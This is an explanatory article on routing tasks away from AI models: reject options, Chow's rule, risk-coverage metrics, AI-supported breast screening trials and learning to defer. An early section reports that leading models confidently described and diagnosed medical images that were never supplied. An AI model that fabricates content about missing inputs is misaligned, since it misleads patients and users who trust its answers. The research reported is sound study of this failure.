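# Routing tasks away from an AI model when inputs fall outside its competence

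## What it means to route a task away from a model

Routing a task away from an AI model means sending it to a different model or a person, or declining it, instead of letting the default model handle it. Systems do this because a trained model produces an output for every input, including inputs it will probably get wrong. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1950s, starting with machines that read printed characters. Their names for it include "classification with a reject option", "selective prediction" and "learning to defer".

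Suppose a patient tries to upload a chest X-ray to a chatbot and asks what it shows, but the upload fails and only the text arrives. The system has no evidence about the patient's lungs, so it should point out that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 20 categories of visual question with all the images removed. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images over 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing image, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses.

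### Score, threshold and destination

A system that avoids this failure needs a way to detect the bad input and a way to handle it. Most designs have three parts. The trigger score is a number the system computes for each input or answer to decide whether to route the task away. The threshold is the score at which routing happens. The destination is whatever receives the task.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, built a "support gate" with this structure to catch missing and mismatched images. A vision-language model contains a component, the projector, that converts image data into a form its language model can process. The researchers trained the projector to match each question with its correct image rather than with incorrect ones. A small classifier then turns the strength of the match into a score. They set the threshold so that the gate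 keeps 95% of valid inputs and wrongly rejects the rest. In the X-ray example, a blank input should match the question poorly, so the gate should reject it.

The best route in this case is to ask the user to upload the image again. A radiologist could also take over, but would need the X-ray. A more advanced model would be a poor choice because it would lack the image too. Asadi and colleagues also found that the newest version of a model sometimes described missing images more often than older versions did.

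Abstention means declining to answer, with no other model or person taking over. Deferral means passing the task to a named alternative, either another model or a person. The model or action that takes over is the fallback. Systems that choose between models can use a router or a cascade. A router chooses which model will answer before any of them does. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers first, and the system calls a more expensive one if that answer looks unreliable. A cascade runs both models on hard inputs, but it can use the first answer as evidence, whereas a router has to judge from the question alone.

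*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar trade-off for refusal. A filter that examines only the input needs few resources and works with any model, but designers use it almost entirely to find inputs unlike the training data. Finding inputs on which the model is uncertain usually requires the model's output.

A designer can also train the model itself to refuse. Ahmed and colleagues showed a model each training question four times, with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same general kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained it to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 combinations of model and training run, the share of invalid inputs that the models answered as if valid fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The models also refused some good questions. The rate of these refusals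 ranged from 3.5% to 25% over four training runs of a single model, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that changing how often a model with built-in refusal declines can require retraining it, while a separate gate needs only a new threshold.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar or too hard

Three different problems can make a model likely to fail, and discussions of routing often run them together.

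An input is ambiguous if it supports more than one answer, like a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Further training does not help, because the input lacks the information needed to decide. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it is unlike the data the model was trained or tested on, like a photograph of a shoe given to a model that reads digits. The model may also be weak on an input that is clear and common. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a model that can only draw a straight line between two classes whose true boundary is curved. It will misclassify some inputs near the bends however many examples it is trained on.

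Their survey groups weakness with ambiguity under "ambiguity rejection" and puts unfamiliar inputs under "novelty rejection". Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, treat weakness separately, and their remedy for it is to choose another model. This separation suits routing better because the right destination depends on the cause. A stronger model may well handle the curved boundary, but it has no advantage on the scrawled digit. A person would look at the rest of the address on the envelope to work out that digit. An unfamiliar input calls for a model or a person with experience of that kind of input.

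The causes also affect a model's output differently. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, including some ambiguous ones they had added, and then showed the classifiers pictures of clothing. Their first trigger score was the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Ambiguous digits produced high entropy. For clothing, the entropy of the same image could be low, high or anything in between in different networks trained on the same data. These classifiers have to divide all their probability among the ten digits even when the picture shows a shoe, and nothing in their training determines how. A density estimate, which measures how common similar inputs were in the training data, did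 separate clothing from digits in suitably trained networks, but it could not tell ambiguous digits from clear ones.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) reports the same split over a larger set of detectors. Scores based on output probabilities did well at finding ambiguous images, while detectors based on distance from the training data found unfamiliar images but missed the ambiguous ones. A system with only one kind of score is therefore likely to miss either ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs.

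Ambiguity can push a language model's uncertainty scores in either direction. Some questions have several correct answers, and a model that alternates between them looks uncertain although every answer is right. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the usual methods then predict errors that do not occur. Underspecified questions have the opposite effect. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models tend to settle on one reading and answer with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores are lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Asking the same model again helps little if it settles on the same reading every time, but comparing its answer with a second model's can be more informative. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers with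 the lowest single-model uncertainty, models disagreed significantly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

The missing X-ray is an unfamiliar input. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training data contain no absent or mismatched images, so training never shapes how the model responds to them. On their account, the model in effect fills in the image that the question makes likely, which explains how it can be confident on an unfamiliar input.

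A model can also be right on an input outside its competence. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six standard tests of visual understanding without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The wording of the questions revealed much about the answers. A small text-only model, trained on questions from a chest X-ray test with the images removed, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions it had not seen.

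Whether such lucky answers should count in a model's favour depends on the purpose. They earn marks on an exam, but in a clinic, a correct guess about an X-ray that nobody supplied is still a failure. The support gate therefore measures whether the image supports the question, not whether the answer would be correct. In other settings, an unfamiliar input is a legitimate task that the model might do well. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. Some of those predictions would probably have been right, but the designers had no data to show which ones.

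### Chow's rule

Given a probability of error, how high must it be before refusing is the better choice? The engineer C. K. Chow worked on this question for character recognition in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the rule its general form. The derivation takes only a few lines. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's best answer to input x is wrong. Let an error cost E and a refusal cost R, and let a correct answer cost nothing. The expected cost of answering is then p(x) × E. The cost of refusing is R, whatever the truth turns out to be. Refusing is cheaper when

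p(x) × E > R, or equivalently p(x) > R / E.

Suppose an error costs $10 and a referral to a specialist costs $1. The threshold is 1/10, so the system should refer any input with more than a 10% chance of error. Answering an input with a 4% chance of error costs $0.40 on average, which is less than a referral, while answering one with a 25% chance costs $2.50, which is more. If 80 of 100 inputs have a 4% chance of error and 20 have a 25% chance, answering all of them costs $82 on average and referring all of them costs $100. Answering the 80 and referring the 20 costs $52 on average.

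Errors often differ in how much harm they do. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the rule for two classes, in which each type of error has its own threshold, equal to the loss from refusal divided by the loss from that error. Suppose the loss is 20 for missing a disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for referral to a specialist. The system should then report "no disease" only when the probability of disease is below 1/20, or 5%, and "disease" only when the probability of no disease is below 1/2. Everyone whose probability of disease is between 5% and 50% goes to the specialist.

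Many organisations cannot express the cost of an error in the same units as a specialist's time. They can instead set a maximum error rate and ask the system to handle as many tasks as possible within it, or fix the share of tasks it must handle and ask for the fewest errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, differing only in where the cut-off falls. The system orders inputs by expected error cost and refuses those above the cut-off.

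The rule assumes a fixed penalty for refusal, but when the task goes to a person who also makes mistakes, the penalty varies from one input to the next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) therefore proposed learning to defer, a method that takes that person's errors into account.

### How to measure a routing system

Coverage is the share of tasks the model keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on those tasks. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage. It also reduces selective risk if the trigger score tends to be higher on tasks the model would get wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

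Imagine a model that makes 12 errors on 100 tasks. Sorted by trigger score, the 50 tasks with the lowest scores contain 1 error, the next 30 contain 3 and the last 20 contain 8. Three possible thresholds give these points on the curve, with costs computed at 10 per error and 1 per referral:

| Tasks kept | Coverage | Errors on kept tasks | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 12 | 12% | 120 |
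| 80 | 80% | 4 | 5% | 60 |
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 2% | 60 |

The last two rows cost the same because the middle group of 30 tasks has an error rate of exactly 10%, which is Chow's threshold at these prices. A trigger score that carried no information about errors would leave the selective risk at about 12% at every level of coverage. A perfect score would route away only the 12 tasks the model gets wrong, which would reduce the risk to zero at 88% coverage.

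Drawing the curve requires only the order of the scores. In an early test of digit-reading systems, NIST, the US standards agency, collected a confidence value for every character and used these values only to decide which answers to discard first.

Chow's rule compares a probability with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated confidence as well as a good ranking of answers. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. Near the threshold, overconfidence can make the rule accept answers it should route away. If the limit on errors is 10%, for example, the rule accepts answers with a stated confidence of 95%, even if 15% of them are wrong.

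A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless as a trigger for routing. A model that is right 88% of the time and attaches 88% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which tasks to route away because it is the same for all of them. A model that attached 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would be very badly calibrated, yet its confidence would rank every right answer above every wrong one.

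AUROC measures the ranking alone. It is the probability that a score ranks a random problem case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two problem cases have trigger scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one problem case and one harmless case. The problem case has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

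The AUROC depends heavily on which problem cases the testers choose. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, and used the entropy of its output to detect images of anything else. The AUROC was 0.94 when those images showed house numbers and 0.89 when they were photographs of other everyday things.

An AUROC also summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a working system uses only one. At a given threshold, the relevant figures are recall, the share of true problems that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose 1,000 requests reach the medical chatbot and 50 of them lack their image. A detector that flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 good requests, has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.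 If just 5 requests in 1,000 lacked their image, the same recall and false positive rate would give about 4 correct flags and 100 false ones. When problems are rare, then, even a detector that scores well will mostly send other people or models tasks that the original model could have done.

### When the probability of error is unknown

Chow's rule is optimal if p(x) is known. Hu lists exact knowledge of the probability distributions among the theory's assumptions and concedes that this assumption may never hold in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls such knowledge impossible. Real systems use an estimate of p(x). Developers usually check the estimate and use it to set the threshold on examples held back from training.

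That procedure works as long as new inputs resemble the held-back examples. It is no longer reliable under distribution shift, a change between the inputs a model was built on and those it receives in use. Suppose a hospital adopts a scan-reading model and keeps every scan with an estimated error probability of 5%. At the prices used above, errors on 100 such scans should cost 50, while referring the scans would cost 100. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the true error rate on these scans rises to 15% while the model's estimates stay at 5%. Errors now cost 150, more than referral, but the system still keeps every scan. A risk-coverage curve measured with the old scanner would not show this change. Hendrickx and colleagues note that standard evaluation assumes the test data are representative of the place where the model will be used, including examples of the kinds of input it should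 refuse.

If the error rate has risen evenly, the hospital can label some new scans and lower its threshold. Inputs that could never have occurred in the original data pose a harder problem. The probability of a label y given an input x is p(x, y) / p(x), and for such an input both terms are zero, so the original data define no probability of error to estimate. The model still produces a score, but in the clothing experiment that score was arbitrary. If the score is lower, and so safer, for a picture of a shoe than for a legible but untidy 7, no threshold on it can route the shoe away and keep the 7.

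## Breast screening in which AI leaves uncertain scans to radiologists

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms to find cancers early. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each scan independently. Only five or six women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming that scans are normal. Many programmes are also short of radiologists. A model that cleared the easy scans would relieve that shortage, provided it did not miss many cancers.

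In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral, in which the model classifies the scans it is confident about and a radiologist decides the rest.

### Two thresholds

The model scores each scan from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. The system classifies scans that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. Classifying the high-scoring scans as suspicious is called the "safety net" because it can catch a cancer that a radiologist would overlook. Scans that score between the two thresholds go to a radiologist, who reads them without seeing the model's classification.

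Scans with middling scores therefore go to a radiologist. Chow's rule also defers middling scores when a missed cancer and a false alarm are weighted differently, but Leibig and colleagues did not assign weights to these errors. They looked for thresholds that would increase the number of cancers found without increasing false alarms.

Their data came from about 1.19 million scans of 453,104 women at eight German screening sites. They randomly divided the women from six of the sites into 70% for training the model, 15% for validation, which they used to set the thresholds, and 15% for testing. They kept the other two sites for a further test. For each pair of thresholds, they used the model's classification for scans scoring below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and the radiologist's original decision for scans in between. They then calculated the combined sensitivity (the medical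 term for recall, the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). For their main results, they set the thresholds so that 97% of the validation cancers scored above the lower one and 98% of the normal scans scored below the upper one.

### Why the combination beat the radiologist

At the two new sites, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The model did worse when it decided every scan alone, with 84.6% and 91.3%. Decision referral reached 89.8% and 94.3%, improving on the radiologist by 2.6 points of sensitivity and 1.0 point of specificity (calculated before rounding). It also cleared 63% of the scans as normal.

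These results are compatible because the model's errors were concentrated in the middle of its score range. Its AUROC was 0.951 on all scans from the new sites but 0.982 on those it classified confidently, where it outperformed the radiologists. When it worked alone, it also had to classify the uncertain scans, on which it did worse than the radiologists.

The table shows how this can work for 100 women with cancer and 1,000 without. The totals match the published results to the nearest whole number, but the split between the rows is invented.

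| Model's score | Cancers found: radiologist | Cancers found: model | Cancers found: combination | False alarms: radiologist | False alarms: model | False alarms: combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3 cancers, 630 healthy) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (37 cancers, 350 healthy) | 30 | 25 | 30 | 37 | 67 | 37 |
| High (60 cancers, 20 healthy) | 55 | 60 | 60 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 85 | 90 | 66 | 87 | 57 |

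The combination misses two cancers among the low-scoring scans that the radiologist would have found, but finds five more among the high-scoring scans. It adds 15 false alarms among the high-scoring scans and avoids 24 among the low-scoring ones.

Other thresholds changed the balance between sensitivity, specificity and the share of scans the system cleared. When the lower threshold was set so that only 95% of validation cancers scored above it, and the safety net was stricter, the system cleared 73.8% of scans at the new sites. Specificity rose by 2.5 points and sensitivity stayed about the same. With a more cautious lower threshold and a looser safety net, the system cleared only 44.5% of scans. Sensitivity rose by 6.1 points, but specificity fell by 2.4 points.

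Leibig and colleagues ran this simulation on old scans and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result from the model, right or wrong. They also included only cancers that screening had detected, so the radiologist's 87.2% is a share of the cancers that the two readers found between them. Cancers that both readers missed are not in the data, so the simulation could not show how many of those the model would have caught or tagged as normal.

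### PRAIM

The PRAIM study tested decision referral in working clinics. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the scans of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each scan. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

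The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, used one model to identify normal scans and another for the safety net. Its developers had used earlier German scans to set the thresholds so that about 60% of scans would receive a "normal" tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In the study, 56.7% received the tag and 1.5% triggered the safety net. The tag appeared in the radiologist's worklist before reading began. If the radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but it had triggered the safety net, an alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

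Radiologists still read the scans tagged as normal and could overrule the tag. The model's coverage was therefore zero, meaning it decided no scans by itself, whereas in the simulation it had decided most of them.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

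More than half of the additional detections were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. The detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 for DCIS and from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 for invasive cancer, though the increase for invasive cancer could be due to chance. Some cases of DCIS would never become invasive, and finding those exposes women to treatment they do not need. Eisemann and colleagues left the extent of this overdiagnosis to be measured in later follow-up.

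The safety net accounts for many of the cancers found in the AI group. The model's score exceeded the upper threshold for 3,959 women. For 2,233 of them, a radiologist using the software had seen nothing suspicious and so received the alert. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, 541 of these women were called back, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because each scan also had a second reader who could have noticed some of the cancers.

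In the same group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues show one cancer found through the safety net and one that the software tagged as normal. Both were invasive tumours that measured 9 mm before treatment. Neither radiologist saw the first until the safety net alert, after which both changed their assessment. Both radiologists overruled the software on the second.

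### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM's main weakness is that scans were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the normal tags before deciding. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because the AI software lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once during part of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

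As a result, radiologists used the AI software for 59% of the scans with a normal tag and 53% of those without one. Cancer is much more common among scans without the tag, so even this small gap gave the control group more than its share of cancers and biased PRAIM's results against the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that usage rates of 61.7% and 66.8% would create a 13.6% difference in measured detection rates even if radiologists performed equally well with and without the software.

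The researchers had to replace their original analysis plan. They used the radiologists who read each scan, and whether it had a normal tag, to estimate the probability that the scan would end up in the AI group. They then applied overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to scans that could easily have gone to either group and little weight to scans read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used the software. Before weighting, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and the callback rate was 44.5 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. Weighting widened the gap in detection and reversed the gap in callbacks.

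Several checks support the correction. Adding age, breast density and screening round to the calculation left the gain at 17.6%. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, gave a difference of only 0.8%, though the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. Some doubt remains that random assignment would have removed, because the weighting balances only the factors it includes and treats all scans without a normal tag as one category. Within that category, 3.7% of the AI group's scans were above the safety net threshold before weighting, against 3.3% of the control group's. Differences between radiologists and sites may explain this, and the weighting partly accounts for them.

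### If nobody read the normal scans

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which no radiologist reads the scans tagged normal. Those scans all get a final "normal" result, so the AI group loses 20 of its 1,679 cancers, which radiologists had found among them. The modelled detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's and the callback rate was 15% lower. The number of scans to read fell by 56.7%.

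The trade-off looks favourable on these figures. Radiologists had called back 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged normal, or about 95 for each cancer found, compared with about seven per cancer across the whole AI group. *PRAIM*, Vara's own account of the study, presents the scenario as "a practical path forward" for programmes short of radiologists.

But the 20 cancers are a minimum, because they include only those that radiologists noticed on scans the model had labelled normal. The model may have missed others that the radiologists missed too. Doctors usually diagnose such cancers between screening rounds, as interval cancers, after a scan that seemed clear. Eisemann and colleagues followed women for at least 200 days after screening, long enough to complete the records of cancers found at screening but too short to count interval cancers. Any bias that remains after the weighting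 also affects the scenario.

### MASAI

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides a randomised comparison and a count of interval cancers, but it tested a different arrangement from decision referral. A radiologist read every scan, and the AI score determined only whether a second radiologist also read it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read scans scoring 10. For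 scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. The 0.7% of scans that it failed to score went to standard reading by two radiologists.

Only 7.2% of the scans scored 10. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Those in the AI group still found more cancers, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 compared with 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was almost the same, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

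The AI group did better even though only one radiologist read most of its scans. The radiologists in that group also had the scores and the marks on the images, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from sending scans to the right number of readers. Most of the additional cancers were invasive (53 of 76), unlike those in PRAIM. Detection of low-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase, although the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade.

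*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit.

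The trial therefore showed that interval cancers did not become much more common with half the reading work, but it did not establish that they became rarer. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

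Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers that appeared afterwards. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening round and others might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these cases.

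### What the normal tag does to attention

A radiologist who knows that the software has tagged a scan as normal may look at it less carefully. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a safety net alert, and 99 seconds for scans that triggered the safety net. These times do not isolate the effect of the tag, because normal scans are often easier to read and would take less time anyway. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, where radiologists read similar scans without seeing the tags.

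A more direct comparison is the rate at which radiologists found cancer in scans that the software had tagged as normal. In the control group, where the software calculated tags but did not display them, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 such scans, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, where at least one reader was using the software that displayed the tag, radiologists found 20, or 0.13 per 1,000. They would have found about 36 at the control group's rate.

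That is consistent with less careful reading, but the numbers are small and the two groups differed in other ways. Radiologists sent almost the same share of normal-tagged scans to a consensus conference in both groups, 5.2% with AI and 5.1% without, so they had not simply stopped raising concerns. Even if the tag caused the entire shortfall of 16 cancers, the safety net would have led to the detection of several times as many, unless the second readers would have caught nearly all of the 204 without it.

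MASAI's designers wanted the scores to influence readers, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms if they know that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans, and miss fewer cancers if they know that it is common among high-scoring ones. They saw the risk score from the start but were told to turn on the image marks only after reading the scan themselves. The interval cancer results suggest that any loss of attention to low-scoring scans did little harm overall. But the marks on higher-scoring scans might have compensated for some losses, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

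Radiologists often overruled the software when it pointed to cancer. In PRAIM, they rejected about half of the safety net alerts they saw. In MASAI, the scans with the highest scores, about 1.2% of the total, had a special label, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9%. Many of the rejected alerts were probably false alarms, but some may have been cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine the rejected PRAIM alerts in follow-up.

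### New sites and machines

A threshold set on old scans can fail at a hospital with different patients or equipment. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the model working alone used a single threshold, set to match the radiologists' sensitivity on the validation data. At the two new sites, it was 2.6 points less sensitive than the radiologists there. With its original thresholds, decision referral still outperformed the radiologists at these sites, but the gain in sensitivity was smaller than the 4.0 points measured at the familiar sites.

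Results also held across machines from three manufacturers. The test excluded other makes, which had produced 12.3% of the scans and contributed to the training data, so it was a better test of new hospitals than of unfamiliar equipment. PRAIM covered five manufacturers and 119 radiologists, and its researchers allowed software updates during the study, as in ordinary use.

MASAI was narrower, with four sites all in southwest Sweden, one type of X-ray machine and one AI system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women...* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists these limits and adds that the readers had moderate to high experience. A programme with less experienced radiologists might get different results from having most scans read by a single radiologist.

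How the work is divided between AI and radiologists also seems to matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, compares MASAI's 29% increase in detection with the 4% increase in a trial where AI replaced one of two radiologists. The review calculates an average across these and a third study but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

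Transpara's developers had calibrated it to place about 10% of scans in the highest category, but in MASAI the share was 7.2%. A programme can watch for such changes without knowing which women have cancer, and Vara monitored its software's output during PRAIM. However, a stable share of normal tags does not prove that the tags are correct. Neither threshold in decision referral tests whether a scan is out-of-distribution, so the system could tag a scan from an unfamiliar machine as normal instead of sending it to a radiologist.

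### Which evidence comes from the vendor

Vara paid for both studies of decision referral. For the 2022 simulation, it helped collect and analyse the data used to develop the model, and helped prepare the paper. For PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues state that Vara helped design the study, interpret the data and write the report. Three of the authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists whose practices used its software. Two researchers who did not work for the company did the statistical analysis, and Vara employees reviewed it.

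The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded MASAI but had no part in its design or analysis. The best independent evidence therefore concerns a system in which a person reads every scan. The case for leaving normal scans unread by a person rests on a simulation and a modelled scenario, both from studies that the vendor funded. Outside researchers can check part of that case because the anonymised PRAIM data and the statistical analysis code are public, though the code used to train Vara's models is not.

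## CoDoC and learning when a clinician is more reliable than the model

A confidence threshold depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, but not on whether the person who receives the case would do better. Madras and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack dark pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

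Learning to defer trains the deferral rule on the errors of both the model and the person. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind built for medical scans, is a simple version that works with existing diagnostic software.

### A threshold that defers the wrong cases

Suppose a skin clinic sees 100 pale lesions and 100 dark ones. The model misjudges 20 of the pale lesions and 10 of the dark ones, while the doctor would misjudge 30 pale and 2 dark. A threshold that defers every case with more than a 15% chance of model error sends the doctor all the pale lesions.

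| Arrangement | Errors on pale lesions | Errors on dark lesions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Doctor decides everything | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Threshold defers the pale lesions | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Clinic defers the dark lesions | 20 | 2 | 22 |

The threshold leads to more errors than either the model or the doctor would make alone. Moving the threshold cannot produce the best arrangement, because lowering it defers both kinds of lesion and raising it defers neither.

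The better rule compares the model with the doctor. Let q(x) be the probability that the model's best answer to input x is right, and e(x) the probability that the expert's answer is right. Count each error as a cost of 1, and let c be the cost of asking the expert on the same scale. Keeping the case then costs 1 − q(x) on average, and deferring it costs 1 − e(x) + c. Deferring is cheaper when

e(x) − c > q(x).

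For the dark lesions, e is 0.98 and q is 0.90, so the clinic should defer them if it counts asking the doctor as less than 0.08 of an error. For the pale lesions, e is 0.70 and q is 0.80, so the model should keep them even if the clinic gives the doctor's time no weight. If the expert were equally accurate on every input, e(x) would be constant and the rule would become a fixed threshold on the model's confidence. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's rule is this special case.

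### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody knows q(x) or e(x) in advance, so the system has to learn them from examples that include the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Madras and colleagues gave their model two outputs, a prediction and a probability of deferring. During training, the system incurs the model's loss when the model decides and the expert's loss when it defers. Training can change the model but not the expert. The researchers tested the method on simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain.

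Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended this loss to tasks with more than two classes. They found that on one set of photographs the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant.

A simpler method trains a classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers to the expert when the expert's predicted accuracy is higher than the classifier's. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this gives the optimal rule. Its weakness is that the classifier learns without regard to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a model that can only separate classes with a straight line, applied to two groups of cases, where the expert is always right on the larger group. A line fitted to all the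 data probably suits neither group. The best system would fit the line to the smaller group and defer the larger one to the expert.

To train the classifier and the deferral rule together, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. A model that sorts images into ten classes gets eleven outputs, and the system converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. It then picks the option with the highest probability. The loss on one training example is

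loss = −log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer).

Here y is the correct class, m is the expert's answer, and [m = y] equals 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. The term −log p(y) is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is large when the correct class has a low probability, so training raises that probability. The other term does the same for "defer", but only on examples the expert gets right. When the expert is wrong, training raises only the probability of the correct class, which lowers the probability of "defer".

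In a hypothetical group of identical-looking lesions, 60% are benign, 40% are malignant, and the expert classifies 80% correctly. The loss is lowest when the probabilities for "benign", "malignant" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.8, or 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 after dividing by their sum, 1.8. "Defer" has the highest probability, which is correct because the expert's 80% accuracy beats the 60% the model would achieve by always answering "benign". The loss is called consistent because minimising it gives the optimal rule when data are unlimited and the model can represent any function. The loss can also include a penalty for consulting the expert.

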